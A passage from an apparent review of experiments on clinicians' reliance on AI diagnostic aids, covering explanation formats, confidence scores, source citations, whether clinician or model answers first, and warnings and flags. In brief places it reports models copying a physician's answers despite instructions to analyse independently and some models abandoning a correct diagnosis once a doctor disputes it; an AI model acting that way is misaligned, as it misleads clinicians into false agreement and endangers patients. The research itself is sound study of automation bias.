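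The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in different formats. The standard output gave one diagnosis in about 63 words, often with a brief rationale. The ranked list gave five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, each with a short justification. The step-by-step (chain-of-thought) output gave the reasoning for one diagnosis in about 189 words. The researchers left the model's own mistakes in the output.

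| | Standard output | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
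| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also did 7.2 points better than the group given the standard output, but that result is fragile. The interval was 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar traits.

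Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last row of the table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step output about as often as the standard output (30.4% versus 30.6% of the time), although the step-by-step output contained three times as many words of reasoning.

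The gain over the standard output seems to come from cases in which the model was right. The group sizes and percentages allow a rough reconstruction. When asked for steps, the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists followed its right diagnoses about 92% of the time, which accounts for about 74 points of that group's accuracy. With the standard output, the model was right in 15 cases, and radiologists followed its right diagnoses about 89% of the time, which accounts for about 67 points. This 7-point difference is as large as the whole gap between the two groups.

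Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis can still miss the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outscored every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. At most about 6 points of that score came from the fifth of cases in which the model was wrong. By this estimate, radiologists rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses but reached the right one in no more than about 30% of those cases.

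Because the model's accuracy differed between formats, the researchers ran two checks. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did best, which suggests that the format has some effect of its own. When they kept only the cases in which the model's correctness was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning gave no significant gain. The three groups with AI scored between 89.6% and 95.8% on those cases, so the model must have been right in nearly all of them. This check therefore can't show how the formats compare when the model is wrong.

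Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis at least as often when its step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the explanation. Whatever the reason, few seem to have rejected a diagnosis because its explanation was flawed.

The ranked list did worst, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, yet most radiologists still gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so readers stop looking for a sixth. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't listed. It doesn't explain why they passed over the correct diagnosis when it was second, which may have happened because the list was ranked.

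All the follow rates for wrong diagnoses are based on few cases. The model made only four errors in the step-by-step format and five in the standard format, and not all of them were on the same patients. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes unaided, as the Spanish family doctors in the previous section did. The size of the gap between 80% and 30% is therefore uncertain, but the experiment does not support the idea that longer reasoning exposes more errors than a short answer.

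### Heatmaps, boxes and example images

Earlier experiments on image-reading models had similar results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two vignettes came without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

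Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This test was about as favourable to explanations as it could be, because the heatmaps clearly showed the flaw.

| Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% | No heatmap | Heatmap |
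|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They clearly did not restore clinicians to the accuracy they had without AI, but the experiment doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, because the interval runs from a small additional harm to a recovery of more than half the loss. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia for whom the model highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

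Malcom and Smith report Jabbour's own comment that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not what it inferred from them. A doctor who sees colour over the spine has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density stands in for age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A line of text such as "this result depends mainly on the patient's age" would take much less interpretation.

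In a 2024 experiment comparing two types of explanation, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly informed the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes were right in 92.8% of cases and those with example images in 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

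Physicians shown boxes also spent less time on the advice and agreed with it faster, whether or not it was right. The researchers think these physicians relied on the advice without verifying it. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so a hospital that asked its staff which they preferred would not have discovered the effect. Because every physician saw some explanation, the experiment can't show whether either type was better or worse than none.

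Adding an explanation to an AI's answer often changes accuracy very little, but it can raise confidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of influential areas raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which did not test clinicians on patients, participants scored 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but became more confident. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that the confidence of 16 clinicians rose significantly with the tool, while their accuracy did not.

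### Confidence scores

A confidence score can direct a clinician's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were correct. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, says his team saw models assign the same numerical confidence to patients unlike any in their training data as to textbook cases.

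Clinical tests of confidence displays are small. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. When its confidence was 90% or higher, their accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with no score, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

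The caution at low scores is believable, but the evidence for a loss of accuracy at high scores is weak. All the clinicians viewed the screens in the same order, starting with the images without a score, so practice or fatigue could explain the difference. The statistics also look inconsistent, because the paper reports the 1.5-point drop as significant but not the 8.7-point drop at low scores. The abstract also describes a substantial rise in trust at high scores, but the results show only a slight rise that could be due to chance.

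Two studies from 2026 showed medical experts why or where a model was uncertain. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, five experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells, first with an uncertainty score and then with an explanation of the uncertainty. The explanations lowered their confidence in wrong classifications that the model had marked as uncertain, but the reported improvement did not extend to wrong classifications made with high confidence. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians who saw where a model was uncertain trusted its outlines of diseased tissue more and reviewed them faster, in 38.6 seconds on average instead of 45.2. Greater trust and speed are welcome if the outlines are right, but they don't measure whether the physicians caught more errors.

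Bad input exposes a deeper limit. A model can be sure of its calculation and have no good reason to be sure of the weight. Its confidence in a dose should be roughly a product:

P(dose right) = P(weight right) × P(dose right, given the weight)

Suppose a model is 99% sure of the dosing rule and the arithmetic but, if it checked, would put the chance that a six-year-old really weighs the recorded 44 kg at 30%. Its confidence in the dose should then be about 30%. A model that assumes the record is right will report 99%, which is correct under that assumption. Testing calibration on cases with clean records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chance that the record is right is always close to 100% in those cases.

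### Hedges and questions

Language models can also express doubt in words. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" two points out of five. To earn full marks, a model must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, explain the main sources of doubt and, where relevant, name a next step that would reduce it. The distinction also matters for alert fatigue, because a warning that ends every answer doesn't help clinicians tell which answers to check.

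Lange and colleagues built a framework called BODHI that makes models state uncertainty and ask for missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that one model went from asking an appropriate clarifying question in less than 8% of cases to 97%, and another from zero to about 74%. For the 660 mg dose, asking "How was this child's weight measured?" would be far more useful than a general disclaimer. But the team has tested BODHI only on vignettes, and these figures describe the models' behaviour, not clinicians'. They also don't show how often the models would ask when nothing was missing, and unnecessary questions matter as much as false alarms.

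### Links to sources

Many clinical tools now cite guidelines or papers so that doctors can verify an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use such citations. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions. Unlike Spitzer's radiologists, the physicians first answered alone, which may itself affect how people treat advice. They then saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

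The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Judging the citations was worthwhile on average, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92.0%) when they saw no support for the model in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought a citation supported it. No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians who saw support had presumably mistaken a passage on the right topic for proof.

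Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations or include a group without them, so the gap doesn't show that a misleading citation caused the physicians to give in. A physician already half persuaded by the answer may have read the passage more generously, and wrong answers that seem to have support may also be more plausible to begin with. Still, the result undermines the assumption that doctors who examine a source will catch the error, because these physicians had to rate every source before they could continue.

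Most users of real tools are under no such obligation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier study in which people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 online workers checked news claims with an AI's help and could reveal the underlying documents without leaving the page. They rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but consulted them less when a written explanation was also available. The participants were lay people, not clinicians, but the result suggests that a fluent explanation can lead people to consult less of the evidence it summarises, and that a designer who wants users to see a fact should put it on the screen.

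### Showing the premises

An explanation consists of premises and the reasoning from them. The experiments above, like most of those in the previous section, tested errors in the output. An explanation can reveal bad input only if it shows the premises. The case of the six-year-old whose weight was recorded as 44 kg instead of 20 kg shows how the displays differ.

| Shown beside "660 mg" | What the reader can learn from it |
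|---|---|
| "This drug is dosed by weight, so I multiplied the recommended rate by the child's weight." | The reasoning is sound |
| "Confidence: 99%" | The model is sure of its calculation |
| "Please verify before prescribing." | Something could be wrong, as with any order |
| A link to the dosing guideline | The rate of 15 mg/kg is right |
| A link to the weight field | The record does say 44 kg |
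| "Weight used: 44 kg. Age: 6. Typical weight at this age: about 20 kg." | The weight is more than twice what one would expect |

Only the last line gives the reader a reason to doubt the dose, because it sets the premise beside independent information. The calculation "15 mg/kg × 44 kg" alone would help a paediatrician who knows what six-year-olds weigh, but perhaps not a tired doctor who mostly treats adults.

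A treatment plan may depend on dozens of facts, and clinicians wouldn't read a screen that listed them all. Designers could choose the most important ones by calculating how much the answer would change if each were wrong. For example, a dose proportional to weight more than doubles if pounds are mistaken for kilograms, so the screen should show a child's weight but not their postcode.

The same approach could be used for a false statement in the record. A summary could show "cold milk advised for symptoms" with the date and author of the original note, instead of including the advice among its own recommendations. For a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, the tool could write "This plan assumes acid reflux, which comes from your question. The model has not assessed other causes of the chest pain." A doctor who is certain of reflux may not reconsider, but would at least know that the plan is not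 a second opinion.

The evidence for such displays is indirect. The heatmaps showed that a model was relying on something irrelevant, and clinicians still followed it. A premise in plain words, next to a value that contradicts it, should be much easier to interpret than a coloured patch over a bone. But the students in the prescribing simulator often opened the right reference and missed what it contained, so making the information easy to read may not be enough. The dosing experiment proposed in the previous section could test this by adding two groups of doctors, one that sees the model's reasoning in words beside the 660 mg dose and one that sees the weight, the age and the typical weight.

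## Experiments on whether the clinician or the model goes first

A display that works well beside a finished answer may work differently if the clinician sees it before thinking about the case. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads "acid reflux" on the screen before considering a patient's chest pain may judge every later fact by how well it fits reflux. Asking the doctor for a diagnosis first avoids this. But if the tool then passes that diagnosis to the model, the model may anchor on it and repeat it back to the doctor.

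### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Lopez and colleagues took the real clinicians' assessments in their tests from this trial. The tool was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

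Physicians in the clinician-first group answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool and could revise their answers. Those in the model-first group pasted in only the case and read the model's analysis before writing their own. The tool could then produce a table of agreements and disagreements, which listed each diagnosis, whether the clinician, the model or both had proposed it, and a short critique. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

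| | Clinician first | Model first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | 27 |
| Completed cases | 146 | 108 |
| Average score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Model's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses (29 sampled cases per group) | 48% | 3% |
| Model's list included all of a clinician's next steps (same cases) | 52% | 24% |

Physicians averaged 75% without AI and did better with AI in either order. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. The model-first group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient.

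That advantage is weak evidence that the model's answer should be shown first. The model alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who simply followed it would have scored well.

The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's own answers before they opened the tool, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. These earlier answers also show where the tool did harm. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four points, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of those 12 fell by one point and the other by two. The trial has no such figure for the model-first group because those physicians never recorded an answer of their own. A hospital that always shows the model's answer first would also lack this data.

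### How independent the model's list was

The tool's instructions required the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that it wasn't. Everett and colleagues then sampled 29 cases from each group, all from two of the six vignettes, and compared the model's lists with what physicians in the clinician-first group had written before using the tool.

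The model's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen them and in 3% when it had not. The 3% is a rough measure of how often the two lists would match just because both fit the case. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and 58 cases from two vignettes is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 cases to one.

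The instruction failed because a language model generates its text from everything in its input, including the physician's answers it was told to set aside. Lopez and colleagues found content steering across eight models despite a similar instruction.

This undermines the table as a check. If the doctor pastes in "acid reflux" and the model lists it too, the table marks reflux as proposed by both, and the doctor will naturally conclude that two analyses agree. But about 13 of the 14 complete matches in the sample would probably not have occurred if the model had seen only the case. In the clinician-first group, 97% of physicians said the tool's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from reading their own diagnoses again.

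The table can still help. The model listed five diagnoses and the physicians three, so even a complete match left two alternatives. A diagnosis marked as the model's alone adds something the physicians had not listed, and the critique may give evidence against reflux even in a row marked "both". But a clinician should treat agreement in such a table as close to worthless unless the tool hid the clinician's answers from the model.

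### Provisional reads in radiology

A model that sees only an X-ray cannot anchor on the radiologist's read, so earlier studies of such models isolate the effect of order on the human. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Some saw the AI's output with the image. The others recorded a provisional read before revealing the output, and could then revise their read.

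| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional read |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 8 |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding they had reported and the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Rated the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

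*For the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

The AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% confidence. Findings just above and just below that threshold look much alike, so a sudden jump at the threshold in how often radiologists reported them shows the flag's influence. The jump was 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's output immediately and 11 points when they saw it after a provisional read.

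Reading first thus made radiologists less likely to follow the AI's flags, whether wrong or right. Those who committed to their own read first changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had differed. They had in effect anchored on their first read. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. They were also less likely to want a colleague's view when the AI disagreed. For critical findings that they reported and the AI did not flag, they wanted one in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group. These differences are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists, but they suggest that committing first has a drawback. For example, a doctor who has already settled on 660 mg may dismiss a correct query about the child's weight.

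Clinicians' responses may also depend on who gave the first opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The marks looked the same, and the researchers revealed their source in half the cases. The radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This is some evidence against the argument that wrong advice does equal harm whether it comes from a colleague or a machine, though the AI's errors may have been easier to spot, since many were marks on harmless calcium deposits.

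Most of that extra scrutiny went into removing false marks. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed one. They also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI.

### Order and expertise

Whether the person or the model goes first may affect experts less than beginners. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describe the same study. The detailed figures come from the preprint,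 so the journal's may differ slightly.

The researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was correct about 80% of the time. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's output, or saw the output from the start and then reconsidered their answer after it was hidden. Some received only a prediction and a confidence score, while others also received an explanation, which a language model wrote in one version.

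Order made no clear difference to final accuracy, which was 2.0 points lower when physicians answered first (confidence interval −9.1 to 5.0). Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right on some images where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. Among physicians given the language model's explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI went first. Adjusting for experience and other traits reduced the gap to 12.1 points (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6). There was almost no gap among physicians given only a prediction.

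Xu told Columbia DBMI that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference", and the preprint calls the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians go first. The figures for physicians do not support that much certainty.

The measure of deference is also doubtful for this task. Without AI, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, since they had a photograph but no history or examination. Each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. At that accuracy, roughly seven in ten would get all of those images wrong on their own, and could be counted as deferential even if the AI had not influenced them.

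The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that physicians resisted wrong advice while lay people did not. Lay people started at 69.7% and lost 21.1 points when the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer. Physicians had only about 11.5 points to lose. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The share classed as deferential was 6.7 points higher among the students (0.4 to 13.0). But less skilled participants are more likely to meet the definition of deferential by chance, so even this comparison doesn't clearly show that expertise protects clinicians.

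Stronger support for answering first comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it or with no AI. Half the advice was misleading. The paper cautions that the benefit may not come from timing alone, because the trainees who went first also had to produce an answer, commit to it and review it. This caveat also applies to every clinician-first design.

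### Doctors who answered first and agreed more

One medical study found the opposite of what anchoring predicts. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic model called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone and then reviewed PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. PULSE received only the case in both arrangements.

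The doctors who answered first ended up agreeing with PULSE more than those who had its output from the start. The correlation between a doctor being right and PULSE being right was 0.72 to 0.88 in the first group and 0.29 to 0.75 in the second. PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 35 cases. The published percentages imply that each doctor who answered first was right in at most three of those cases, while each of the others was right in three to 14. Overall accuracy was similar because the doctors who had the output from the start also rejected more of PULSE's correct answers.

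The groups were tiny and contained different people, so individual skill may explain much of this. Still, the junior specialists revised far more often than the radiologists, who almost never did. The junior specialists had reason to revise, as they averaged 34.6% alone and PULSE scored 57.3%. After seeing its output, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. Committing to a diagnosis first did not stop them from revising, but it did not enable them to recognise PULSE's mistakes either. It gives clinicians an answer to compare with the model's, and how they use it seems to depend on how much they trust the model and how much work revising takes.

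### Separate answers, then a comparison

In the best-supported design, the clinician and the model answer separately. The tool sends the model the case without the clinician's opinion, hides the model's answer until the clinician has entered a diagnosis, and then shows both. This keeps either first answer from influencing the other. It also makes agreement informative again, in the sense of the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, because the model can no longer agree by copying the clinician.

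Neither of Everett's groups worked this way, because in one the model had seen the clinician's answers and in the other the clinician had seen the model's. In 10% of the trial's clinician-first cases, the model left out the comparison table, so ordinary software should build it from the stored answers. The software should also keep the model's first answer on the screen during later discussion, since some models drop a correct diagnosis as soon as a doctor disputes it.

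Giving the model "only the case" is harder in a hospital than in a trial because the patient's record may already contain other clinicians' opinions. A triage note may begin "known reflux, usual pain", and yesterday's plan may repeat that assessment. Designers could remove earlier clinicians' assessments from the model's first input and add them for a second analysis. If the diagnosis changes, the doctor can see that it depends on a colleague's opinion.

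Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated a workflow in which an AI and a specialist read each retinal photograph separately and a second specialist settled any disagreement. They used 6,904 photographs that three specialists and the AI had each labelled without seeing one another's labels. The simulated workflow needed about half as many human readings as one with two specialists and an arbitrator, and accuracy did not differ significantly for two of the three diseases. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI.

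The workflow corrected most of the AI's false alarms but far fewer of its misses. It caught 46% to 54% of the misses for diabetic eye disease, depending on the specialists, and 3% to 30% for age-related macular degeneration, on which specialists often disagree. If the AI and the first specialist both miss a disease, they agree, so nobody reviews the case again.

### Two opinions from one record

Those readers looked at the same photograph, and signs too faint for the AI were often too faint for a specialist. A wrong record is a harder problem because the shared evidence is false. For the six-year-old recorded as weighing 44 kg, the doctor and the model would each calculate 660 mg independently, and the comparison would show complete agreement. Being better at arithmetic would only make them more likely to agree on this wrong dose.

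The chance that bad input gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(clinician misses) × P(model misses, given that the clinician missed)

If the clinician and the model each miss 30% of bad input and their misses are unrelated, 9% gets past both. The second opinion adds nothing if they miss exactly the same faults, because 30% still gets through.

Comparison worked in one exchange in Everett's trial. The tool reported that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the temperature in the case was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician could catch the error because the recorded temperature was correct. If someone had typed 101.6 °F by mistake, the physician and the model would both have reported a fever.

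Having the clinician and the model answer separately is therefore most useful when the clinician's diagnosis is wrong, because the tool can withhold that diagnosis from the model. But the diagnosis may already have shaped the record. A doctor who is sure of reflux may not ask whether the pain spreads to the arm or order an ECG, leaving the model without the most important facts. The model could still point out that there is no ECG if its instructions include checking for missing information.

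For the other kinds of bad input, the clinician or the model needs information from outside the record they share. A doctor could estimate the child's weight by eye before the tool shows the recorded one. An estimate of 20 kg would conflict with the recorded 44 kg before anyone calculated a dose. Comparing the recorded weight with an earlier one would also work, unless the earlier one is a copy of the same mistake. To catch a false line in an old discharge note, the doctor may have to ask the patient or whoever wrote the note.

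## Experiments on warnings, disagreement signals and forced checks

Comparing a doctor's answer with a model's exposes an error only if the answers differ, and they won't differ if both start from the same wrong patient weight. Designers have other ways to make a doctor look again, each of which depends on a different condition being met.

| Device | What the doctor might see with the 660 mg dose | What has to go right |
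|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes. Check all doses." | The doctor still reads the warning and works out what to check |
| Mark on a conflicting data item | The weight in amber, with "unusual at age 6" | The software compares the weight with the age |
| Second model as critic | "This dose assumes 44 kg. Please confirm the weight." | The critic notices what the first model missed |
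| Model assigned to argue the opposite case | "This dose may be wrong because the weight could be in pounds." | The argument is about the weight and not something harmless |
| Forced check | A box for the doctor's own estimate of the weight, before the dose appears | The question concerns the faulty item |

Other kinds of bad input would need different safeguards. An old discharge note that recommends cold milk may not contradict anything else in the record, so the software would have nothing to flag, but a critic with enough medical knowledge could object. A doctor who is sure that a patient's pain is acid reflux may need an opposing argument, or a question about what else could cause it.

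### Warnings that the aid can be wrong

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to add, and Kunar and Watson tested how strong it has to be. In each of three experiments, 40 people from a university panel learned to spot growths on mammograms and then searched images with the help of software. The software put a box around 60% of the growths, boxed the wrong place for 20% and marked nothing for the other 20%. Half the participants first read about the benefits of the boxes, and the other half read about their drawbacks.

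A mild warning that the boxes could lead people to miss cancers made no difference. In the second experiment, one group read a warning that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other group read an instruction to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over boxes on healthy tissue, but still found about as many of the correctly boxed cancers. In the third experiment, cancers appeared in 10% of images instead of 50%, and the same warning reduced only the false alarms.

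The unmarked cancers most closely resemble a model's failure to object, and the strong warning had no detectable effect on those in either experiment. The warning made people doubt visible boxes, but apparently did not make them search harder when there was no box. In the second experiment, the warned group spent about 1.6 seconds on each image and the other group 1.7. Kunar and Watson had no group with a neutral message, so the warning may look beneficial partly because telling the other group to use the boxes made that group perform worse.

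*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested the effect of telling people how often an AI is wrong. Its 175 student participants acted as clinicians and sorted tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of those ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for students given no information about its accuracy. The warning did not make students reject correct recommendations more often.

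Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy. The group warned about errors did do better than the group told about accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. The only statistically significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and only in the second half of the trials with AI. The students given no information followed the AI's mistakes most often, yet afterwards they gave the most accurate estimate of its error rate (22%, when the truth was 17%), so knowing how often an aid errs evidently doesn't tell people which answers to doubt.

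In a second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases made students less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. A third experiment added a group who worked without AI. Although the warning partly protected the students who used AI, they still made more errors than this group. The students could see the right answer in every sample by comparing the colours, so a general warning may help even less where checking is harder.

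There is less evidence from clinicians. The Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which is far more instruction than a line of text could give. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a more specific warning for a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, the warning combined the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. A signal that varies from case to case should hold attention longer than a fixed sentence. But if the colour reflects a model's confidence in its calculation, it would probably reassure a doctor about the 660 mg dose.

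A fixed warning also can't reveal when a tool starts to fail, because its wording stays the same before and after the fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an imagined system that screens patients for heart conditions reliably for months and then suddenly begins to miss murmurs. The paper lists faulty input as one cause of such malfunctions.

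Doctors may not discover the fault from experience either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI falsely classified some fictional patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although they recovered at the same rate as the other patients. The same thing happened when the treatment had no effect. The label misled physicians as a false statement in a record would, and most of them did not use the evidence from their own patients to overrule it.

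### Marks, certainty and the all-clear

A mark on a data item shows the doctor where to look. The wording of the mark matters, and so does what the software shows when it finds nothing. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested both in four experiments with 152 students. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, with the software's message beside the image. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images.

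The flag read "Cancer Present" in two of the experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, one version left the remaining images unlabelled and the other labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did. They missed the fewest when flagged images were labelled "Cancer Present" and the others had no label. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four versions.

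The result for wording is hard to interpret. Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as how much more often people missed cancers the software had not flagged than those it had. That difference was larger with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely", yet the best version overall used "Cancer Present". The measure rises when people find more of the flagged cancers or miss more of the others, so a high value doesn't always indicate harm. In the version with "Cancer Likely" and no other messages, students missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. This is weak evidence against tentative wording.

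The evidence against an explicit all-clear is stronger, because the radiologists tested by Bernstein and colleagues also missed far more cancers after a false "normal". This counts against showing "weight plausible for age" whenever a weight passes, which is one form of the separate weight check proposed in the theory section. It might be safer to show a message only when a weight fails the check or the check can't run, but clinicians would then have to learn what a blank means. A simple weight check might also be wrong much less often than the students' all-clear, which was wrong for 10 of 190 images, so a hospital should test both versions.

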